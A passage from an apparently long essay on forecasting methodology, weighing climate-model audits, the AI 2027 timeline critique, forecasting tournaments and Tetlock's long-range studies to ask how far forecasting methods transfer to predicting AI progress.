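The chance never falls below 50% in this table, because the best guess stays at 0.08. This illustrates Bishop and Trout's argument about India that the method remains the better bet however unfamiliar the domain, though by a shrinking margin. The argument assumes that AI's differences from other domains are as likely to help the method as to hurt it. A sceptic may think they mostly hurt, since a sudden change of pace is bad for anything that relies on the past. If she halves the best guess to 0.04 and adds 0.20 of uncertainty, the chance is 57%. If she lowers the best guess below zero, the baseline becomes the better bet.

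Estimating the added spread runs into the extrapolator's circle, because nobody can calculate the 0.20 without knowing how the method does on AI. Researchers can estimate the other figures from outcomes. Readers can at least ask a forecaster which value she is assuming for the spread. Someone who treats a method's record in other domains as settling how well it works on AI is assuming a value near zero, and someone who dismisses that record completely is assuming a very large one.

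The size of the allowance for differences between domains matters once there are even a few results on AI. Suppose the method does worse than the baseline by an average of 0.05 on seven AI questions. With no allowance, the results from other domains still have slightly more weight than these seven, and the method's estimated advantage falls from 0.08 to about 0.02. With an allowance of 0.20, the seven AI results have four times the weight of the results from other domains, and the estimate falls to about −0.02, which favours the baseline.

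## Grading a forecast by its procedure alone

Premise 4 requires that the forecaster applied the tested method. Readers usually see only the date she predicts and her account of how she reached it. They need a way to check that account, and the check is useful only if forecasts that pass it are more accurate than forecasts that fail.

J. Scott Armstrong, the forecasting researcher who tested decomposition on tobacco and postcards, built the most ambitious tool for such checks. He isn't the Armstrong who studied old predictions about AI. In 2007 he and Kesten Green used the tool to evaluate forecasts of global warming, and enough years have passed to compare their verdict with the temperatures that followed.

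### Armstrong's forecasting principles

In the mid-1990s Armstrong's project began turning research on forecasting into rules. Forty experts contributed to the handbook, *Principles of Forecasting* (2001), and 123 others reviewed it. Each principle tells a forecaster what to do in certain circumstances. One is to keep methods simple, and another is to test a method on data that wasn't used to build it. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global Warming*, count 140 principles and acknowledge that the evidence is strong for only 31. Some of the others rest on common sense, which the project accepts unless evidence contradicts it.

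The project's website has software for auditing a forecasting procedure against the principles. The auditor rates the procedure on each principle from −2 (fails to follow it) to +2 (follows it), or marks the principle as irrelevant or the information as insufficient. The ratings are then averaged. A simple average gives "Test the client's understanding of the methods" the same weight as testing a model on unseen data.

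### The audit of the climate panel

Green and Armstrong chose the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, because most of the experts who answered their survey considered its forecasts the most credible. They audited the chapter that evaluates the IPCC's climate models. They judged 127 of the 140 principles relevant but found too little information to rate 38 of those. Of the 89 they rated, they judged that the IPCC had violated 72, including 60 clear violations.

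Green and Armstrong considered four violations serious enough to invalidate the forecasts on their own. The panel had not shown that anyone could forecast long-term temperature better than a "no change" rule. Its models were too complex for such an uncertain subject. The modellers had relied on how well the models fitted past data, and they had not reported errors on data the models hadn't seen. Green and Armstrong recommended "no change" as the appropriate forecast and concluded that predictions of warming were no more credible than predictions of cooling.

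An audit can't support that conclusion. Finding that a forecaster's procedure is bad removes one reason to believe her, but it isn't evidence that nothing will change.

The two men rated the chapter separately, taking about an hour each, and their average ratings were −1.37 and −1.35. The close averages don't show that they agreed on individual principles, and both men had helped develop the software. They invited other researchers to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so by the time they published. They knew of no earlier published forecasting audit. Researchers had tested some of the principles one at a time, but there was no evidence that forecasts with high audit scores were more accurate than those with low scores.

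### Replies from climate scientists and biologists

Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, replied within weeks on the blog RealClimate. In *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), he called most of the principles common sense but objected to how the auditors had applied them. They had given the panel the lowest rating for testing on unseen data because they thought modellers should hold back part of the temperature record. But the models don't use that record to make projections, so holding it back would test nothing. Modellers mainly adjust the models to match the present-day climate, then test them on other climates, such as that of the last ice age. Modellers had also forecast the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo before those effects appeared.

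Schmidt added a parody in which he rated the auditors on six principles of his own. He gave them −2 on five and +2 on the sixth, seeking publicity for a book, and reported a "scientific" average of −1.66, though the correct figure is −1.33. He has a fair point that averaging opinions doesn't turn them into measurements.

A second audit examined the US Geological Survey's forecast that polar bears would decline, which assumed that summer sea ice would shrink. In *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2008) audited two of the survey's nine reports. They judged that the forecasters had properly applied only 15% of the relevant principles in one report and 10% in the other, and had clearly contravened an average of 46%. In their rebuttal, the biologists Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues (2009) rejected every one of the auditors' claims and added that the principles were too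 ambiguous and subjective to use for auditing science at all.

If Schmidt is right, an outsider can't grade a procedure without knowing the subject nearly as well as the forecaster does. If the biologists are right, even raters who know the subject could disagree about what the principles require. Either problem would make premise 4 hard to check with a general list. Poor documentation is also part of the problem. Green and Armstrong found the chapter so hard to follow that they sometimes couldn't tell whether it contained the information they wanted.

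### What the thermometers recorded

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared published projections of global temperature with the temperatures later observed. Its main analysis covers 17 projections from 1970 to 2001, each checked from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection.

The comparison has to separate errors in a climate model's physics from errors in its inputs. One input is future "forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. If people emit less than the modeller assumed, the projection will be too warm even if the physics is right. This matches Goldman's distinction between reliable and conditionally reliable processes almost exactly. Hausfather and colleagues therefore scored each projection on both its temperature trend and how much warming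 it gave per unit of forcing.

A skill score compares a projection's error with the error of a "no change" forecast. A perfect projection scores 1, and one no better than "no change" scores 0. For example, a middle scenario that James Hansen's team at NASA published in 1988 overestimated the warming by about 54%, so its error was roughly half that of "no change", and it scored 0.48. The scenario had assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, and adjusting for this raised the score to 0.79.

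| Projection | Score on temperature | Score on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| IPCC, 2007 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Ten of the 17 projections were statistically consistent with the observed temperature trend, and 14 were consistent once the researchers allowed for errors in the forcing. The average score was 0.69 on both measures. Every projection beat a forecast of no change on temperature, and the lower end of each score's uncertainty range was above zero.

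Green and Armstrong had audited the 2007 projection. Hausfather and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because ten years is too short to support firm conclusions, though it too scored better than "no change". The 17 projections amount to fewer than 17 independent tests, because Hansen's teams supplied five of them and all 17 were for a single planet that warmed once. Beating "no change" was also easy, since any forecast of warming at less than twice the real rate would do it. But Green and Armstrong had chosen that test, and they had doubted that the panel's forecasts would pass it.

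Schmidt, one of the four researchers, had a stake in the answer, though the team published its data and code. Forecasting researchers also ran their own tests, with less favourable results. *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* (2009), by the auditors and a colleague, applied the panel's 1992 projection of 0.03°C a year to the years from 1851 to 1975. The projection's errors were more than seven times those of a "no change" forecast. But the panel had projected that rate for a future with far higher emissions than those of the nineteenth century, so the test mostly measured the effect of giving a model the wrong input.

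Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes made a more serious attempt in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (2011). They compared a leading British climate model with statistical models that extrapolated past temperatures, and the statistical models performed strongly. According to the auditors' later paper, *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, all six extrapolation models were more accurate than the panel's "business as usual" projections over the twenty years to 2007. Their average forecast was warming of 0.007°C a year and slowing, against the panel's 0.030°C. Warming since the 1970s has averaged roughly 0.02°C a year, about two-thirds of the panel's rate and nearly three times the extrapolated one. Extrapolation was competitive over two decades, but relying on it for longer would have meant badly underestimating the warming.

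### Why the checklist misjudged climate forecasts

Much of the research behind Armstrong's principles concerned business and economics, where the relationships between variables often change, but carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way from one decade to the next. Applying the principle of being conservative under uncertainty also requires judging how uncertain the subject is. Green and Armstrong judged this partly by collecting words such as "unknown" and "not fully understood" from the chapter. Many of these described clouds, ice and daily temperature swings. Uncertainty about those affects predictions of how much the planet will warm and where, but leaves little doubt that more carbon dioxide will warm it.

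Some of the auditors' evidence also came from seasonal forecasts. They cited New Zealand's forecasts of regional temperatures, which were right only 48% of the time, and a study in which a simple model beat eleven complex ones at predicting El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, three months ahead. A seasonal forecast depends on the present state of the oceans and atmosphere, whereas a projection for 2050 depends mainly on forcing. For the same reason, someone who can't forecast next Tuesday's weather in London can be sure that July will be warmer than January. The auditors assumed that failure at short range would carry over to long range, which is premise 3 in reverse.

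The audit's principle of simplicity held up better than the audit as a whole. Most of the successful early projections came from simple models of the Earth's energy balance, and the panel used such models for its main projections until 2001. Green and Armstrong had suggested that "well-specified simple causal models" might work for climate. They thought nobody had examined such models for long-term forecasts, but climate scientists had been publishing them since 1970.

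A single case can't establish that following the principles is unrelated to accuracy. To test that, researchers would need raters to audit many resolved forecasts without knowing the outcomes, then check whether the higher-rated forecasts were more accurate. The study by Karvetski and colleagues comes closest. A program graded forecasters' explanations without seeing the results, and its grades correlated modestly with accuracy. Those grades would help someone choose among hundreds of forecasters, but they are little evidence of whether any one forecast is right.

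### Hindcasts and physical understanding

Climate modellers had two credentials that the checklist didn't capture well. The first was their record of hindcasts. Hausfather and colleagues warn that hindcasts aren't always independent of how modellers tune their models. Processes such as cloud formation are too small for a model to represent directly, so modellers set adjustable values for them. A modeller who already knows the past temperatures may choose values that reproduce those temperatures.

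A close match with past data can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Testing the historic tracking of climate models* (2016) found that hindcasts from 22 models were highly correlated with global temperature, but any two series that rise over time will be correlated. A stricter test is cointegration, which requires the gap between the two series to keep returning to a stable level. All 22 models failed it, so their tracking errors accumulated over the long run. This doesn't show how large the errors were or that the models would do worse than extrapolation in future.

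Physical understanding was a better basis for climate forecasts around 1970 than the recent trend. Scientists then thought the world had been cooling for some decades, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted more cooling. The modellers predicted warming because they knew how carbon dioxide affects the Earth's energy balance, and the planet warmed. Bishop and Trout allow people to override a rule in cases like this, where a well-tested theory explains why the rule will fail.

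Even so, some of the early successes were partly luck. Mitchell's 1970 model had the second-highest temperature score in the analysis but scored poorly on warming per unit of forcing. Several models of that decade ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them too sensitive, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled. In a 2019 RealClimate post, one of the researchers wrote that the study should increase confidence that today's models get things right "for mostly the right reasons". The "mostly" is justified, because the score on warming per unit of forcing revealed errors that the temperature score had hidden.

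AI forecasters can hindcast too, but only over the few years for which measurements exist, and they usually know those measurements before they choose a curve. They also lack anything like the physics of carbon dioxide. They rely on patterns in data, such as the growth of time horizons, and nobody can derive from more basic facts how long those patterns will last.

### The critique of the AI 2027 model

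In April 2025 a team that included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems surpass human programmers and researchers within a few years. A separate document forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a system that does the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. The forecast used two kinds of simulation. One extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons, and the other started from progress on a benchmark and added estimates of the time needed to close each remaining gap. These methods are versions of trend extrapolation and decomposition, which both have good records elsewhere.

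That June a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Like Green and Armstrong's audit, it came before the outcome was known, but titotal went through the equations and published code and varied the inputs to see how the results changed, rather than using a general checklist.

The main target was a curve on which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the next two take 0.9T and 0.81T, and the total for all doublings is T/(1 − 0.9), or 10T. If the first takes five months, the time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever it was at the start.

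The table shows how this affects a forecast of when the horizon reaches 167 hours, or one working month. The five-month figure is illustrative.

| Time horizon today | Months to reach 167 hours, constant doubling time | Months to reach 167 hours, each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 | 31 |
| 1 minute | 66 | 38 |
| 1 second | 96 | 43 |

If the doubling time were constant, a system limited to one-second tasks would be four years further from the goal than one that could handle 15-minute tasks. If the doubling time shrinks as the forecasters assumed, the gap is only a year. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed 10% shrinkage and very little on the measured horizon. The blogger argued that the forecasters had too little reason to choose this curve, and that curves predicting very different futures also fitted the existing data. The forecasters' main reason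 was that long tasks may differ less from one another than short ones do. A system able to do a two-year project, for example, might need little extra skill to do a four-year one. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the shrinkage should be 10%.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted that the critique had found some mistakes, said they would mostly fix them, and gave its author a $500 bounty. He disagreed that the model was too weak to publish and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. He later said the corrections might move their median date significantly.

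The exchange was more productive than the one about climate because the forecasters had published their code and anyone could check the main findings with arithmetic. The critic could use the code to test claims, while Green and Armstrong could only look for such claims in a chapter. A reader does not need to be an expert on AI, or to decide whether the conclusion is too early or too late, to confirm that the starting value barely matters.

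The critique couldn't show how accurate the forecast was. The dates for some of the scenario's predictions have since passed, but the outcomes don't settle whether the model was sound, because luck can make a sound model miss or a flawed one succeed, as Mitchell's did. The critique did undermine the forecasters' claim to extrapolation's track record, because Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts tested constant average rates of change. Nobody has tested a rule in which growth accelerates to infinity on thousands of past series.

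### RAND's ratings of robustness

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the whole field in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios. They rate the signals for robustness but caution that the ratings don't measure predictive accuracy. Accuracy would be hard to measure because, as they point out, the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration.

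They see value in some of the inputs, because trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware and the relationship between computation and performance has been regular so far. They also note that estimates from several methods have moved towards earlier dates, and treat this agreement as stronger evidence because the methods are independent. That independence is doubtful, since survey respondents, traders and modellers all read about the same new AI systems and often about one another's forecasts. Green and Armstrong's principles include a warning that agreement among experts is only weakly related to accuracy, especially when the experts talk to one another, and it applies at least as well here as it did to climate forecasts.

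The RAND team recommend that independent researchers test influential AI models as strictly as climate models are tested, by attacking the assumptions, varying the inputs and comparing predictions with outcomes. The blogger attacked the assumptions of *AI 2027* and varied its inputs. Climate scientists had to wait decades before they could compare their predictions with outcomes.

The RAND report discloses that language models, mainly GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, wrote its first draft, while human researchers directed, reviewed, fact-checked and revised the work. A reader who judges by procedure might mark the report down for this, particularly because it recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and three such organisations made those models. The disclosure doesn't show that any sentence is biased or wrong, but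 it gives readers a reason to check the report's claims against its sources. Most forecasts of AI include less information about how they were written.

### Twelve dates from one method

An auditor who confirms that a forecaster used trend extrapolation learns less than it might seem, because the method allows many different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster extrapolates METR's time horizons from February 2026 until they reach a working month. She can fit the trend to models released since 2019, 2023 or 2024, and these fits give very different doubling times. She can also choose between all tasks and only the private ones, and between a 50% and an 80% success rate.

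These choices give twelve combinations, all faithful applications of the method, with dates ranging from January 2027 to November 2029. Allowing the doubling time to shrink, as *AI 2027* did, would add many more combinations. The forecaster can choose whichever one she prefers and describe it in a paragraph that any auditor would approve.

The other methods leave even more room for different answers. Davidson's reference classes and Carlsmith's six steps each produced results that differed by more than a factor of twenty. RAND researchers note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and use the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. Changing the wording of a survey question can move the median forecast date by ten to fifteen years.

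An auditor can ask the forecaster to publish all twelve dates and say which she prefers, so that readers can see how much of her answer came from the method and how much from her own choices. With a series as famous as METR's, she can only partly commit to those choices before calculating, because she probably knows roughly what date each would give.

### Departing from the rule

Forecasters can also follow a rule and then change its answer. *Esoteric Reliabilism*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, argues that people often do worse when they depart from reliable rules, because those who care about reliability look for cases in which the rule will fail and are overconfident about their ability to find them. If so, widespread belief in reliabilism could leave people with fewer true beliefs. By reliabilism's own standard, most people should then follow good rules without asking how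 reliable each one is in the case at hand. "Esoteric" in the title describes a theory that may be true but that only a few people should use as a guide.

The argument supports a strict default in which forecasters publish the rule's answer and list any adjustment separately. Readers can then score both over time and see whether the adjustments help. Green and Armstrong's checklist includes a similar principle of limiting subjective adjustments to quantitative forecasts.

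The argument is weaker when it isn't clear which rule applies. In 1970 the "no change" rule and the recent cooling trend were both simple and respectable, and following either would have been a mistake. Climate modellers departed from both successfully because they had a theory that predicted what would happen and explained why, and that other scientists could test in other ways. A forecaster who moves an AI date from 2031 to 2036 because 2031 feels too soon, or to 2028 because progress feels fast, has no such theory.

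## What resolved AI questions show about long-range forecasts

Auditing a forecasting procedure can't show how accurate it is, because that requires scoring forecasts. The largest set of scored forecasts that includes AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The AI experts and superforecasters among them gave very different estimates of the risk of extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

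### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three are benchmark scores, on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

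| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, though they too gave the actual results an average chance of only one in four. If the questions were independent tests, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities shows that the results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the other group's. But all four results largely reflect one development, the rapid improvement of large language models. If they count as a single test, the ratio is nearer 3, which is a fairly weak reason to prefer the experts.

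Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

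In both subjects, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The specialists' lead on AI may therefore mean that they understood their field, or only that specialists expect fast progress in their own field and AI happened to progress quickly. Results from two subjects aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

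### People against simple rules

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

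Yet individual participants failed to beat the simple rules of forecasting "no change" or continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. "No change" does well on such questions but would have done very badly on the four AI results. For example, no AI system had won Olympiad gold by 2022, so the rule would have assigned that event zero probability.

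Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the largest gap between groups, so combining forecasts mattered much more than choosing whose forecasts to use. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than a forecast of "no change", and they were no more accurate than trend extrapolation.

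These results moderately support the use of tested methods. Trend extrapolation did well on new questions in several subjects, compared with people chosen for their knowledge or forecasting records. The superforecasters' records, earned mostly on geopolitics, predicted their accuracy on new questions less well, at least on AI. But the extrapolation rules' overall scores combine questions about hydrogen prices with questions about mathematics benchmarks, so they don't show how well extrapolation works on AI alone. A forecaster can extrapolate a series of MATH scores, but to forecast an Olympiad medal she would also have to judge which scores lead to one.

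Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most forecasters share. If nearly everyone underestimates the pace of progress, the median forecast will be too low.

### Other scored forecasts of AI

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU. Sarma and colleagues report that the actual scores fell far into the upper tails of the predictions, and that the superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind were furthest off. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports instead that experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did. The two accounts may describe different years, since Sarma and colleagues add that machine-learning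 researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. If so, the researchers seem to have learned from seeing their errors, which people making forecasts for 2050 can't do yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, whose median date for AGI was 2050 in spring 2026. Superforecasters who answered the same question gave 2047. They had been more sceptical about AI than the experts in 2022, so they may have changed their minds more. In another 2026 report on the panel, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This casts doubt on the panel's date for AGI only to the extent that benchmark scores bear on AGI.

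Other forecasts have been too fast. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their *AI 2027* predictions for 2025. On the predictions with numbers, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be roughly on schedule. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 23 months become 35, which moves the date to early 2028. They had reasons to be lenient with their own work, although they still found slower progress than they had predicted. The grade also covers only the scenario's opening months, so it barely tests the accelerating growth that titotal had criticised.

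### Short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would help to show whose long-range estimates to trust.

Forecasting skill may be unrelated to people's views on extinction, but 38 questions measure skill poorly, and a noisy measure can hide a real link. Suppose the true correlation between skill and some risk estimate is 0.3, and lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variance in people's scores. The expected correlation between their scores and the risk estimate would then be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.08, so the organisers would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant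 result.

Even a clear correlation would help only if people who are accurate three years ahead are also accurate decades ahead. To find out, researchers need old long-range forecasts that they can score.

### The trouble with old forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser looked for long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to rely on predictions of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises.

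Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that automation would advance by 2000 from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast was that about 232 million Americans would be 14 or older in 2000. Researchers looking for the true figure found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people only from the age of 15.

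Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so it is usually impossible to check their calibration. Few exercises compared the forecasts with a simple rule, so it is hard to tell whether the questions were easy. Often nobody planned to check the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard. Because hardly any exercises were controlled experiments, a difference in accuracy between two methods could be due to the people who used them.

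Muehlhauser's criticisms cover the technology forecasts that Fye and colleagues graded, as well as the studies by Albright and by Kott and Perconti. He commissioned the Fye researchers to grade a new set of long-range forecasts, and found those results hard to learn from too. The finding that only 14% of technology forecasts beyond ten years came true on time is therefore a rough guide at best.

He thought Tetlock's work came closest to what he wanted. But most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were for only one to six months ahead, and the 25-year questions Tetlock had asked experts for *Expert Political Judgment* had not yet resolved in 2019.

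### Bombs and borders over 25 years

By 2022 many of those questions had resolved. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chances that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose these slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

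The table shows the average Brier scores. The base-rate rule gives every country the same probability, the share of cases in which the event happened. No forecaster could have known that share at the time.

| Subject and years ahead | "No change" | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
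| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

After five years, the nuclear specialists had done no better than a forecast of "no change", and the non-specialists had done slightly worse. But after 25 years, the specialists' error was less than half that of "no change". The 2022 tournament is still at an early stage, when few things have changed, so its participants' failure to beat "no change" over three years is weak evidence about the accuracy of their forecasts for 2050.

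On border changes, specialists did no better than other well-educated people at any range, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is much better defined than the causes of border changes. So subject knowledge may help with long-range forecasts only where people understand what drives events.

The evidence is thin. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage depends largely on India, Pakistan and North Korea. For countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, specialists had given an average probability of 72%, and non-specialists 52%. Participants spent about a minute on each country. Their scale had no values between 0 and 10%, and 65% of answers were 0. Tetlock and colleagues concede that asking easy questions about a calm period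 of history made good results more likely.

Part of the study concerned a method. If a risk stays constant, a forecaster can calculate the chance over several periods from the chance f in one period:

chance over T periods = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event is equally likely in each five-year period until it happens, a 20% chance in five years implies 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. The participants' answers fitted this formula better than simple addition, but most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues say that the top forecasters were more coherent in their reasoning as well as more accurate. However, their regression showed no significant link between expertise and how closely people followed the formula, so the results are at most a hint that following it made anyone more accurate.

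### When "no change" fails

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that predicting "no change" can do well until something changes. If a worldwide pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year, it takes 50 years to arrive on average. Until it arrives, a forecaster who says 0% every year has a better record than one who says 2%.

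The Brier score corrects this only slowly. In each quiet year, the forecaster who says 2% adds 0.0004 to her total error, while her rival, who says 0%, adds nothing. In the year of the pandemic, she adds 0.96 and he adds 1. If it comes in year 30, her total is 0.972 and his is 1, a lead that one ordinary question could erase. If it comes after year 100, he is still ahead. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster loses −ln(p) when something happens that she gave a probability of p, so the rival's loss would be infinite.

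Sempere also suspects that quick feedback teaches habits that suit only short-range questions. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months but may be a bad one for the next 20 years. This could help explain why the superforecasters were so far off on AI, though nobody has tested it.

Tetlock and colleagues found the same problem in a question about nuclear weapons. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. The best-regarded forecasters lose the most when a disaster happens that they had considered less likely than others did. The superforecasters who put the risk of extinction from AI at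 0.38% are in the same position, but nobody could score their forecast after an extinction.

### Records and rare events

Overestimating the probability of rare events barely worsens forecasters' scores, so the error is hard to detect from their track records. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a trillion questions to detect it in a forecaster who knows the true probabilities but never gives one below 1%.

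Suppose a forecaster never goes below 1% but otherwise gives each event's true probability. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, he errs on only 1% of events, and his extra squared error on those averages about a third of 0.01². Across all events, the average is about a third of 0.01³, or 0.0000003. If he and a forecaster without that floor answer different questions, luck moves the difference between their scores by about 0.3 on a single question. Luck's effect shrinks to the size of the real difference only after about (0.3/0.0000003)² questions, or a trillion. With the logarithmic score, Narayanan and Kapoor put the number at around a hundred million.

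In a tournament, where both forecasters answer the same questions, tens of thousands of questions are enough to tell them apart. Only about one question in a hundred would help do so, which leaves several hundred events with less than a 1% chance, of which perhaps four would happen. Large forecasting sites might eventually collect enough questions. But the results would only show that a forecaster overestimates unlikely events in general, and readers would still have to assume that he also overestimates extinction.

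Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score pushes unsure forecasters towards the high end of their range. A forecaster who thinks the true chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million does best by reporting about 0.5%, which is close to the high end. But 0.5% is her probability given what she knows, so the score hasn't distorted it. The difficulty is that nobody can check whether she should have given the 1% figure even odds.

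Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, is evidence about later forecasts of the same kind. But the most clearly defined questions are often the least important. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agree with the 96% and think the definition is too weak to matter much for policy.

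### Seed questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to use experts' scores on other questions when the forecast that matters can't be scored. In his "classical model", experts answer the real questions along with seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

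Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by at least as much as this one did. With ten seed questions and errors split evenly around the medians, an expert whose ranges contain all ten true values scores 0.55. One whose ranges miss four scores 0.10, and one whose ranges miss six scores 0.002. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight in a combined forecast. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

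The weights tend to look good on the questions used to set them. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested them on 33 expert panels by cross-validation. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, scored the combined forecasts on the rest, and averaged the results over different splits. The weighted forecasts beat a plain average of the experts in 26 of the 33 panels, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. If weighting made no difference, a result that good would occur about once in a thousand times. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, which made the weighted forecasts about twice as informative as plain averages, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high.

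Colson and Cooke's test is good evidence that experts who do well on some questions in a field tend to do well on similar ones, but it doesn't cover the step from seed questions to the real question, which may look much further ahead. The choice of seeds also affects how much weight each group gets. Using the 2022 tournament's AI results as seeds would give the experts more weight than the superforecasters, while using the hydrogen and carbon-capture results would give them less.

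An analyst could test a method in the same way. For instance, she could use a trend rule to forecast dozens of AI benchmarks from their early scores, then give the rule weight in a longer forecast only if it beat both a "no change" forecast and a panel of experts. That would be direct evidence on whether the method's reliability transfers to AI (premise 3), but only over the few years the benchmarks cover.

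### Predicting other forecasters

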